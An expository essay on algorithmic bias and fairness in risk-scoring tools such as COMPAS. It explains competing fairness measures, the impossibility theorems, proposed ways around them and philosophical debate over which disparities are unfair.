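# Zero Algorithmic Bias and the Accountable Choice of Disparities

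## What "bias" and "zero bias" can mean

Algorithmic bias commonly means that a computer system that sorts people produces worse results for some groups than for others. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to shortlist applicants, welfare offices to pick claims for checking, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. The systems make mistakes, which seldom affect men and women, Black and white people, or rich and poor neighbourhoods equally. This has led to calls for unbiased systems, but it is not obvious what would satisfy them. *Bias by Design?* (2025), a paper on AI in health care, notes that the field has no standard definition of bias and that each subfield interprets the word differently. Without first choosing a definition, no one can say whether zero bias is possible or worth wanting.

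### From a person to a decision

Most of these systems reach a decision in three steps. First, the builders pick a target, which is a recorded outcome for the system to predict, such as a missed loan payment, a new arrest, or next year's medical spending. Then a statistical model fitted to past cases turns the information on file about each decision subject (the person whose case it is) into a score that estimates how likely the target outcome is for that person. Finally, someone sets a threshold, and the system flags or selects everyone who scores above it, after which, for example, a bank refuses the loan or an inspector opens the file.

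COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts have used in deciding whether to hold defendants until trial, followed the same steps. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review article on competing measures of fairness, recounts that defendants answered a questionnaire and the tool used their answers to compute scores from 1 to 10 for several outcomes. The most contested outcome was recidivism, which in practice meant a new arrest. The judge supplied the last step. A judge who detained every defendant with a score above 7 would be using 7 as a threshold, even if he or she didn't think of it that way.

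Judgement enters at each step, and probably most of all at the first. A court cares about crime, but its records hold arrests. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* explains a model by the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian that describes this gap. The "construct space" holds the qualities that should ideally drive the decision, the "observed space" holds the data the system has, and the "decision space" holds the results. For example, a university wants intelligent and hardworking students, but it sees only school grades and essays, and uses them to accept, reject or defer each applicant. Grades may not track diligence equally well in every group of applicants, and nobody can check this directly because diligence can't be directly observed.

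Setting the threshold involves a different sort of judgement. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more of the people who have the outcome but also wrongly flags more of the people who don't. The data can't determine how many wrong flags are worth one more correct one.

### One tool, several measures

An invented example helps distinguish the measures. A tool flags people from two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In A, 500 people have the target outcome, so A's base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome) is 50%. In B, 200 do, so its base rate is 20%. The tool flags 500 people in A, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. In B it flags 200, 120 correctly and 80 wrongly.

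| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | all flags ÷ all members | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Share of true cases caught | right flags ÷ members with the outcome | 300 / 500 = 60% | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ members without the outcome | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

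The groups are exactly equal on two of these measures. The tool catches the same share of true cases in each group, and the same share of its flags are wrong in each. The groups differ widely on the other two measures. The tool flags members of A two and a half times as often as members of B, and among people who do not have the outcome, it is four times as likely to wrongly flag a member of A as a member of B.

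All four figures are correct and describe the same 2,000 people. Both error rates count the same wrong flags, 200 in A and 80 in B, and differ only in the denominator. Dividing by the number of flags shows an inspector how far to trust a flag. Dividing by the number of people without the outcome shows those people how likely the tool is to flag them wrongly. Dividing by the size of the whole group gives the false positive share, which is 20% in A and 8% in B.

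Calibration within groups resembles equality of false discovery rates but is stricter. It requires each score to correspond to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group, so that a score of 15% risk means 15% for everyone. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores in the example, "flagged" meets this requirement because 60% of flagged people in both groups have the outcome. "Not flagged" doesn't, because 40% of unflagged people in A have the outcome (200 of 500), compared with 10% in B (80 of 800). Not being flagged is therefore much weaker evidence in A than in B that a person won't have the outcome.

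In the technical literature, an equal share flagged is called statistical (or demographic) parity, and an equal false positive rate is called predictive equality. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) defines equalized odds as equal rates of both true positives and false positives, so the invented tool meets one of the two requirements. Who is worse off depends on what a flag does, which none of these measures captures. If a flag starts a fraud investigation, the blameless members of A carry the heavier burden. If it offers a place on a care programme, the 200 people wrongly flagged get help they may not need, and any complaint would have to come from someone else.

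The public argument over COMPAS was similar. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received higher scores than white ones. Northpointe, the firm behind the tool, replied that this was the wrong comparison and that the scores were about equally predictive for both groups. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* observes that the two sides disagreed about which measure should count as bias, not really about the data.

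### Inaccuracy, difference and injustice

Statisticians use the word "bias" most narrowly. Edenberg and Wood explain that they mean the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value of what it estimates. The invented tool does fairly well by this standard. It flags 500 people in A, where 500 have the outcome, and 200 in B, where 200 do, so it gets both group totals right even though it misclassifies many individuals.

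But whether a tool is accurate depends on what it is taken to measure. The Gradient gives the example of an SAT score, which is an unbiased measure of how good someone is at taking the SAT and can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as promise at university. If the outcome in the invented example is arrest, and the police patrol A's neighbourhoods far more heavily than B's, the tool might predict arrests perfectly and still badly overstate how much more crime there is in A. Edenberg and Wood make this argument about the real COMPAS data. They argue that Black men are re-arrested more often than white men because they more often live where police presence is high and face racial profiling.

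A second use of "bias" covers any difference between groups, with no claim about accuracy. "Disparity" is the better word, because a measured difference alone does not show that anything has gone wrong. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, note that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases relative to it. Whether either is a moral problem depends on what the right distribution of jobs would be and how the actual one came about. Danks and London add that the two figures may not be equally good evidence of a moral problem, since there is a history of workplace discrimination against women but not men.

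In ordinary speech, though, calling something biased usually means calling it unjust. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which much of the later work builds on, defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes unfair results that happen once by accident, as well as systematic differences that are fair. On such a moralised definition, whether a systematic disparity counts as bias depends entirely on whether it is justified.

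Danks and London prefer a neutral definition that covers all of these uses. They define bias as deviation from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are standards, including statistical, moral and legal ones. The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, and sometimes this is unavoidable. They imagine a model that will help allocate health care and so shape the population's future health. If the present distribution is unjust, the builders might deliberately train the model on data that reflect a better one. The data would be statistically biased so that the system could be morally unbiased. They also describe cases where the law forbids using a variable that carries real information about the outcome, so a system must depart from either the legal standard or the statistical one.

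The philosopher Thomas Kelly reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his book *Bias*, Kelly (2022) holds that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". For a bias to be objectionable, the norm must be genuine, not a mere convention or a statistical average. Kishore (2024), reviewing *Bias*, gives the example of a driver who cancels all bookings from Black women and no others, and so systematically breaks a genuine moral norm. Kelly also accepts that norms can conflict, so that following one means departing from another, and that morality can require a person to be biased.

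His account has a weakness that matters for algorithms. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who always gets the same rule wrong, equally often for both teams. His errors are systematic, yet it seems odd to call him biased rather than just bad at the job. Likewise, a model that overstates everyone's risk by ten points is inaccurate, but it is hard to say whom it is biased against. Both cases seem to lack any difference in how relevantly similar people are treated, and people who audit algorithms presumably compare groups to look for such a difference.

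Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a neutral sense. Kelly defends non-evaluative uses of the word in his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025). Edenberg and Wood have a more practical worry. If bias is any deviation from any standard, no system will ever be free of it, and people who would rather change nothing can dismiss the public's demand for unbiased algorithms as incoherent. They point out that the public is mostly asking for an end to prejudice and injustice, which is a coherent demand.

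This is a fair complaint about how people might exploit the neutral vocabulary, but it applies less clearly to Danks and London. They call the bare accusation of bias uninformative and want anyone who makes it to specify the standard, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss. An agency can be made to answer the claim that "this tool wrongly flags blameless members of A four times as often, and that is unjust because the people flagged lose their benefits", and it can't do so by pointing out that statistical error is inevitable.

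In one sense, however, a learning algorithm with zero bias could make no useful predictions about new cases. The data it learns from are always compatible with more than one way of generalizing, so it needs assumptions to choose among them. Computer scientists call these assumptions its inductive bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares them to the assumption that light comes from above, which human vision uses to interpret shaded pictures.

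Standards bodies distinguish unwanted bias from other bias. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), an international technical report, calls some bias "desired" and aims only at outcomes free of "unwanted bias". A draft European standard, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), written with the European Union's AI Act in mind, includes in its scope bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. Engineers can work with that wording, but it leaves much of the decision about which bias is unwanted to the firms that build and use the systems, and it does not mention the people the systems sort.

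### Three readings of "zero bias"

Setting inductive bias aside, a promise of zero bias could mean any of the following:

1. No distortion: the data and the target represent what they are supposed to represent, equally well for every group.
2. No disparity on one chosen measure, such as the false positive rate.
3. No disparity on any measure.

Freedom from distortion is the most modest of these goals and the closest to ordinary good workmanship. Danks and London's example is a self-driving car that is trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh but has to drive throughout the United States. Its makers can fix that by collecting data elsewhere. But even this goal depends on an assumption. Friedler and her co-authors distinguish two that researchers commonly make, often without stating them. The first is that the observed data reflect the underlying qualities reasonably well. The second is that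 all groups are essentially alike in those qualities, so differences in the data come from how society produced or recorded them. Under the first assumption, the base rates of 50% and 20% in the invented example are facts about A and B. Under the second, the gap between them is itself the distortion, and nothing in the table shows which assumption is right.

Clean data would not guarantee justice either. Johnson describes an admissions officer who looks only at standardised test scores and avoids any sign of an applicant's gender. The scores may be perfectly accurate. But Johnson argues that the procedure could still be a form of gender bias if women did worse because they had less access to preparation.

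Equality on one chosen measure is easier to verify and often easy to achieve, but many tools can pass, including useless ones. If a lottery replaced the invented tool and flagged 350 people at random from each group, the share flagged, the share of true cases caught and the false positive rate would all average 35% in both groups. The lottery would find about 245 true cases, compared with the original tool's 420. About half of its flags in A and four fifths in B would be wrong, so the groups would differ in false discovery rate, the one error rate that was equal under the original tool. The original tool's maker could already truthfully advertise zero bias by quoting only that rate. Such a claim is worth little without an explanation of why that measure was chosen.

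Equality on every measure would avoid that objection, and is perhaps what many people take the phrase to mean. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that no method of prediction, human or machine, can achieve it except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

If that goal is out of reach, one alternative is to settle for clean data and accept whatever disparities remain as facts about the world. Another is to question whether the system should be used at all. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed freedom from bias as a criterion for judging computer systems, but Nissenbaum has since called the effort to "solve" bias a "seductive diversion" from asking whether anyone should build them. Danks and London think that in hard cases somebody must compare systems with different biases and pick the least bad, which requires judging whose interests and which values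 count for more. A system's owners can make that judgement without noticing, by adopting whatever measure their software reports. An accountable choice would instead have a named decider, stated reasons, a way for decision subjects to contest it, and consequences if the decider cannot defend it.

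## Why the disparities cannot all be zero

The proof that no tool can equalise every measure grew out of the argument over COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) compares error rates for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The journalists counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag and a new arrest within two years as the outcome. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had not flagged 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

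Northpointe instead compared the defendants who had been flagged. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag indicated nearly the same likelihood of a new arrest in both groups. Both sides had counted correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested whether the gap in false positive rates came from the choice of threshold or from differences in criminal records. The gap persisted across the range of thresholds. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the current charge.

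### The theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, put both complaints into one mathematical framework. They consider any method that gives each person a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the person has the outcome, and they ask three things of it:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome;
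- the same average score in both groups among people who don't.

Northpointe based its defence on calibration, and ProPublica's complaint was about the other two conditions. The theorem is that a method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

The invented groups from the previous section, with base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B, are enough to show why. Suppose the scores are calibrated. If 100 people score 0.15, then 15 of them have the outcome, and their scores add up to 15. The same holds at every score, so the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. The average score must therefore be 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. Now let x be the average score among people without the outcome and y the average among people with it. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

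A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

B: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The equation for A simplifies to x + y = 1 and the one for B to 4x + y = 1. Both hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly, giving 0 to everyone without the outcome and 1 to everyone with it. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless. Equal base rates make equality possible but don't guarantee it, because a poorly designed tool could still make more mistakes about one group than the other.

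### The identity behind the error rates

Chouldechova reached a matching result for tools that simply flag people or don't. It takes four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the tool misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

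Take a group of N people. It contains pN true cases, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are p(1 − FNR)N right flags. Each right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

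FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The invented tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% in A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10% in B, matching the table in the previous section. Only p/(1 − p), the odds of having the outcome, differs between the groups, so it accounts for the whole fourfold gap. The gap follows from the base rates once PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, even if nobody builds it into the tool.

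In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so as long as PPV was about equal, some imbalance in the error rates had to appear. But the identity doesn't require this particular imbalance. ProPublica's counts give a rough breakdown. The odds of a new arrest were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and among those who were rearrested, COMPAS flagged about 1.4 times as large a share of the Black defendants. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offset a little of this, and the resulting false positive rate was 1.9 times as high. Base rates explain a good part of that gap, and the rest depends on how the scores and the threshold happened to spread misses between the groups.

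*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also finds a flaw in how the journalists assembled their two-year data set, which put the re-arrest rate at 45.1%. With a simple cut-off on screening dates, the rate is 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But by the identity, PPV must fall if p falls while the error rates stay the same, so COMPAS flags were probably right somewhat less often than the published 63% and 59% that people quoted in the tool's defence.

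### What a repair costs

The table shows the invented tool's original figures and two ways of closing the gap in false positive rates.

| Version | True cases caught | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 300 / 500 = 60% | 200 / 500 = 40% | 300 / 500 = 60% |
| B, original | 120 / 200 = 60% | 80 / 800 = 10% | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| A, with B's false positive rate and the same PPV | 75 / 500 = 15% | 50 / 500 = 10% | 75 / 125 = 60% |
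| B, with A's error rates | 120 / 200 = 60% | 320 / 800 = 40% | 120 / 440 = 27% |

Suppose the agency wants to lower A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping PPV at 60%. The tool can then make only 50 wrong flags in A, along with 75 right ones. It would miss 425 of A's 500 true cases, up from 200. Raising B's rate to 40% instead, at the same PPV, is impossible because the 320 wrong flags would require 480 right ones, and B has only 200 true cases. Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, with PPV held at the white figure of 59%, would raise the share of missed cases among Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

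The agency could instead equalise both error rates and let the reliability of a flag differ. If nobody can improve the tool for A, this means making it worse for B. One way would be to run the tool on 400 of B's members and flag six in ten of the other 600 by lottery. On average this still catches 120 true cases, but it wrongly flags 320 people instead of 80, and only 27% of B's flags are right. The share of B's members whom the tool sorts correctly falls from 84% to 60%, the same as A's. An auditor could then report equal accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates, although no member of A would be better off. This is called levelling down, and it can also happen outside invented examples. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a result by Pleiss and co-authors that even where measures are compatible, achieving them in practice can require worse performance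 for one group and no improvement for any other.

A more accurate tool for A would be a much better solution, but it still wouldn't bring every disparity to zero. Suppose it wrongly flagged only 10% of A's members without the outcome while still catching 60% of those with it. Both error rates would then match B's, but a flag would be right 86% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. Whenever the two groups have equal error rates, the odds that a flag is right are four times as high in A as in B, because the odds of having the outcome are four times as high in A.

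Harms like these also appear in real data. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) fitted models of diabetes risk to an American health survey. Patients can generally expect to benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. With that threshold for everyone, screening would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%. But doctors would then screen some White patients who could expect more harm than benefit, and would not screen some Asian patients who could expect to benefit.

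### How far the result reaches

Both derivations also apply to decisions made by people. Kleinberg and colleagues point this out about their theorem, and the identity needs only counts of right and wrong decisions, however they were made. An agency that scraps its tool and goes back to caseworkers will still have unequal measures if the base rates differ. The inequality will probably be harder to see, since caseworkers seldom write down a score.

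The theorem also holds approximately. The closer a set of scores comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the situation has to be to perfect prediction or equal base rates. COMPAS was close to neither. In Northpointe's own analysis, the tool gave a defendant who was later arrested again a higher score than one who wasn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. However, the approximate theorem doesn't translate directly into a number of percentage points that a practitioner could use, so how much it matters in practice is open to argument.

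Any one of the disparities can be zero, and the invented tool brings two to zero at once. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a rule can equalise both false positive and false negative rates if it does not also have to be calibrated, as Moritz Hardt and co-authors showed at about the same time. Equalising the share flagged as well is harder. If the error rates are equal, the gap in the share flagged is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the share of true cases caught and the false positive rate. With unequal base rates, this is zero only when the tool flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, as the lottery in the previous section does, so its flags carry no information about the outcome.

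These base rates come from records. Chouldechova cites federal statistics in which American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many defendants with no new arrest may well have offended again. Where the police catch one group's offenders more often, error rates that are equal in the records may be unequal in reality. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the records are accurate, but a disputed base rate is a reason to doubt the measures and sometimes to look for a better outcome to predict.

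### Many groups and small samples

The example so far has two groups, but real populations divide in many more ways. Suppose A and B are each half men and half women, with base rates of 60% for men and 40% for women in A, and 25% for men and 15% for women in B. The overall base rates are still 50% and 20%, but the largest gap has grown from 30 points to 45. If PPV and the share of true cases caught were equal for every group, the false positive rate among A's men would be eight and a half times that among B's women, compared with four times for A and B overall. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) proves that dividing groups further can widen the largest gap or leave it unchanged, but can't narrow it, because a group's base rate always lies between the base rates of its parts.

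The number of comparisons also grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups and 780 pairs, and "no disparity" would have to hold for every pair.

Many of the 40 groups will also be small. If a tool's actual false positive rate is 10% in every group, and an auditor checks it on 50 blameless people from each, chance alone will put most of the measured rates between about 2% and 18%. Two such groups will show exactly the same rate only about 13% of the time, and it is virtually impossible that all 40 will. With 800 people per group, the range narrows to roughly 8% to 12%, so the measured rates will still differ. Chance can hide a real difference as easily as it can create a false one. If an auditor reported identical rates across all 40 groups, a sensible reader would ask how the groups had been merged or the figures rounded.

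### Small tolerances

Several researchers think people have overstated the importance of the impossibility results. Their most practical argument is that hardly anyone needs exact equality. Bell and colleagues allow false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs to differ between groups by a few percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many workable combinations of the three when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20.

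They then tested five real data sets, covering Ukrainian exam results, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and an American population survey. For each pairing of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race, they looked for a list of people that would keep all three measures within tolerance without lowering the list's precision. They found at least one for 29 of the 32 pairings. Whether such a list existed did not depend only on the size of the base-rate gap. In the Ukrainian German exam, the gap between rural and urban candidates was 18 points and no list worked, probably because the outcome was rare overall. For commuting time by race in the American survey, the gap was 21 points, but the base rates were nearer 50%, and lists covering anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people could work.

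These results are encouraging, but the search picked its lists with the outcomes already known, and a forecaster doesn't have that information. The search showed that an acceptable list existed in the data. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find it, so 29 out of 32 is better read as an upper limit on what a model could achieve than as a success rate.

Tolerances also work best for tools that flag very few people. In the invented example, if PPV stays at 60% and the tool catches the same share of true cases in both groups, the gap in false positive rates is half of that share. To keep the gap within five points, the tool can therefore catch no more than 10% of true cases. Using the full tolerance on the other two measures as well raises this limit only to about 15%. Bell and colleagues find that short lists make equality easier and attribute this to the higher precision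 of short lists. That is surely part of the reason, but a tool that flags almost nobody also has a false positive rate near zero and a false negative rate near 100% in every group, whatever its precision.

The conflict is much milder if overall accuracy replaces PPV on the list of measures. When the base-rate gap d is at least twice the tolerance g, Bell and colleagues' formula gives the workable share of all possible pairs of error rates as 4g/d − 4g²/d². With the invented gap of 30 points and a tolerance of five, the share is 56%. The worsened version of B's tool has one of the workable pairs, so this kind of compatibility isn't always desirable.

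Allowing a tolerance reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, and somebody has to choose the tolerance. A tolerance of five percentage points would allow false positive rates of 1% and 6%, even though blameless people in one group would be six times as likely to be flagged as those in the other. Bell and colleagues want the tolerance set in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts.

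More accurate prediction also reduces the conflict, with fewer drawbacks. If the invented tool caught 95% of true cases in both groups and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, 95% of flags would be right in A and 83% in B, a much smaller disparity than 60% against 27%.

### Separating the score from the decision

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) relaxes the premise in the impossibility proofs that a single output must satisfy every fairness criterion. It requires the scores to be calibrated, but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions made by applying one threshold to everybody. A lender who sees calibrated scores has no reason to treat two applicants with the same score differently, and the decisions can still have equal error rates.

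Whether this is possible in a given case depends on how informative the data are. In each group, the share of flagged people who have the outcome must be at or above the threshold, and the share of unflagged people who have it must be below. The invented tool does not meet this condition. If the flag is all the information it provides, then with equal error rates at most 27% of B's flagged members have the outcome, so the threshold can't be higher than 27%. But at least 40% of A's unflagged members have it, so the threshold must be above 40%. No threshold meets both requirements unless the tool flags everybody or nobody. For the tool that catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without the outcome, any threshold between just over 5% and about 83% would work.

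COMPAS scores were informative enough for Reich and Vijaykumar to produce new scores from the Broward County data that stayed calibrated and, at a threshold of 0.54, led to equal error rates for Black and white defendants. The method adjusts each group's scores separately and partly at random, so two defendants with the same original score can end up on different sides of the threshold. The results hold only approximately, and how closely depends on the size of the sample used for the adjustment. The adjustment also reduces accuracy. In a simulated lending example, equalising the chance of a loan for creditworthy applicants raised that chance from 66% to 73% for less educated people, lowered it from 80% to 73% for highly educated people, and increased the lender's loss by about 3%.

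The theorem still holds, so the groups must differ in the average score of people with the outcome, of people without it, or both. Their PPVs also still differ, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* adds that the method requires a human decider who only applies the threshold, which a judge with a defendant in front of her may not do. Still, the method solves the problem for anyone who wanted calibration only so that a score would mean the same thing for everyone, and equal error rates only in the final decisions.

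### Deferring some cases

Another proposal is to let the tool pass some cases to a human instead of flagging or clearing the person. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes models of this kind by Madras and co-authors and by Canetti and co-authors. If base rates are equal across groups in the cases the tool keeps, it can in theory meet every condition on those cases.

To bring A's base rate down to 20% by deferral alone, the invented tool would have to hand over 375 of A's true cases and nobody else, but a tool that could identify those cases would have little need to defer. With a more realistic mixture of cases, it would have to hand over a larger share of the group. Either way, members of A would face a human decider far more often than members of B, which is a new disparity. Deferral relaxes the premise that the tool must judge everyone, but the theorem still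 applies to the whole process, including the human's decisions. An audit of the tool alone would miss the conflict there.

### When people respond to the rule

All of these proposals take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. If people choose the outcome, such as whether to comply with a regulation, the rule and its penalties affect how many choose it, so the base rate depends partly on the system.

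The design has two stages. The designer first equalises the false positive rate and the share of true cases caught across the groups, with some randomisation where the data are more informative about one group. The designer then adjusts the size of the fine or reward that follows a decision, separately for each group, until both groups behave alike and their base rates are equal. PPVs are then equal too, and the table of right and wrong decisions is the same for both groups.

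This is consistent with the 2016 theorem because it brings about one of the theorem's exceptions. It is the only proposal that removes the conflict between error rates and PPV for everyone the system judges. In return, the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. For instance, if complying is more of a burden for members of A, a flag might have to carry a larger fine for them than for members of B. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and to penalties that scale with income, which many institutions already use. They also add two criteria about incentives, one of which requires identical decisions to have identical consequences. They prove that no design can satisfy both of these along with equal error rates and equal PPVs in every setting, though a broad range of settings allows all four.

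The result is theoretical and concerns a model. To use it, an agency would need to know how each group responds to penalties and have the power to set penalties group by group. The outcome would also have to be something people can change in response to a fine or a reward, which rules out predicting whether a tumour is malignant.

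## Whether every unequal measure is unfair

Many writers take the impossibility results to show that some unfairness is unavoidable, so that someone has to decide which kind to accept. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no method can equalise all the usual measures.
2. Fairness requires equality on each of those measures.
3. So every method is unfair in at least one way.

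The theorems prove only that the measures conflict. The argument depends mostly on the moral claim that fairness requires all of them. Anyone who rejects that claim can accept all the mathematics and still think that a tool with unequal error rates treats everyone fairly.

### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the moral claim in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using an imaginary case. Each person randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A forecaster uses the chance on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could forecast better, and she ignores the rooms.

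In Hedden's example, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
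| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 7 / 8 = 87.5% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven measures, and all but calibration within groups differ between the rooms. In both rooms, the coins of people with a score of 0.75 land heads three times in four. The forecaster makes more mistakes in room B only because its coins are closer to even. Hedden thinks the forecaster obviously wrongs nobody, and concludes that none of the ten unequal measures can make a forecast unfair by itself. At most they are evidence of another problem, such as a hidden use of group membership. If calibration is the only one of the eleven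 measures that fairness requires to be equal, the theorems don't show that the requirements of fairness conflict, and a forecast with zero unfairness remains possible.

Hedden asks only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, and leaves open whether the decisions based on it are just. He accepts that a fair prediction can do enough harm to a disadvantaged group that an agency should change it or stop using it. But he would often rather intervene elsewhere, and compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers, where cutting income tax for low earners may be better than complicating the charge. He acknowledges, though, that a firm that sells risk scores can't change the tax code, so it may have to choose between a harmful tool and a less accurate one.

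*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) disputes this division of labour. It argues that predictive models must meet their own standard of justice, "predictive justice", separate from the justice of decisions made with them, and that the engineers are responsible for meeting it.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the labels are an unusual kind of prediction. Anyone can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release a defendant a thousand times, so the makers of COMPAS had to rely on what other defendants did. They argue that this difference matters morally. They imagine two models for pricing a driver's insurance. One learns only from her own driving, while the other learns from many drivers and may charge her more because other people her age have accidents.

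On this view, people have a claim to be treated as individuals, so judging them by what others have done is wrong unless something outweighs that claim. Saving a life can outweigh it, so an emergency doctor should use statistics about patients of the same race if that improves the chance of saving the patient. But the justification might hold only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equal error rates might make it proportionate. Viganò and colleagues argue only that the coin case gives no reason to rule out any measure, and they don't claim to know which one would make the harm proportionate.

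The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that even individual evidence depends on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that one can generalise from a person's own past alone. That works for a coin, but less well for a driver with two accidents in ten years, because an insurer needs other drivers' histories to know what two accidents indicate.

Hedden also gives a second version of his case that challenges the reply. In this version, a calibrated prediction is made about real behaviour, such as loan default, and the borrowers are then assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the prediction still treats nobody unfairly because of their room. Such a prediction would ordinarily be based on other borrowers, so learning from other people does not seem enough to make unequal error rates unfair. A more important difference, which Hedden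 himself points out, is probably that a random room has no effect on anyone's life, whereas race affects both how people behave and what the records contain about them.

David Gray Grant defends equal error rates in another way. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, lists him among philosophers who have tried to restore criteria that their colleagues had dismissed. Grant asks what qualifies someone for a decision. The forecaster makes errors only if the actual toss counts as the truth. If a coin's chance of heads is what matters, the forecaster classifies everyone correctly, and both error rates are zero in both rooms. The coin case is then not a counterexample, because equally qualified people have equal chances of the right treatment.

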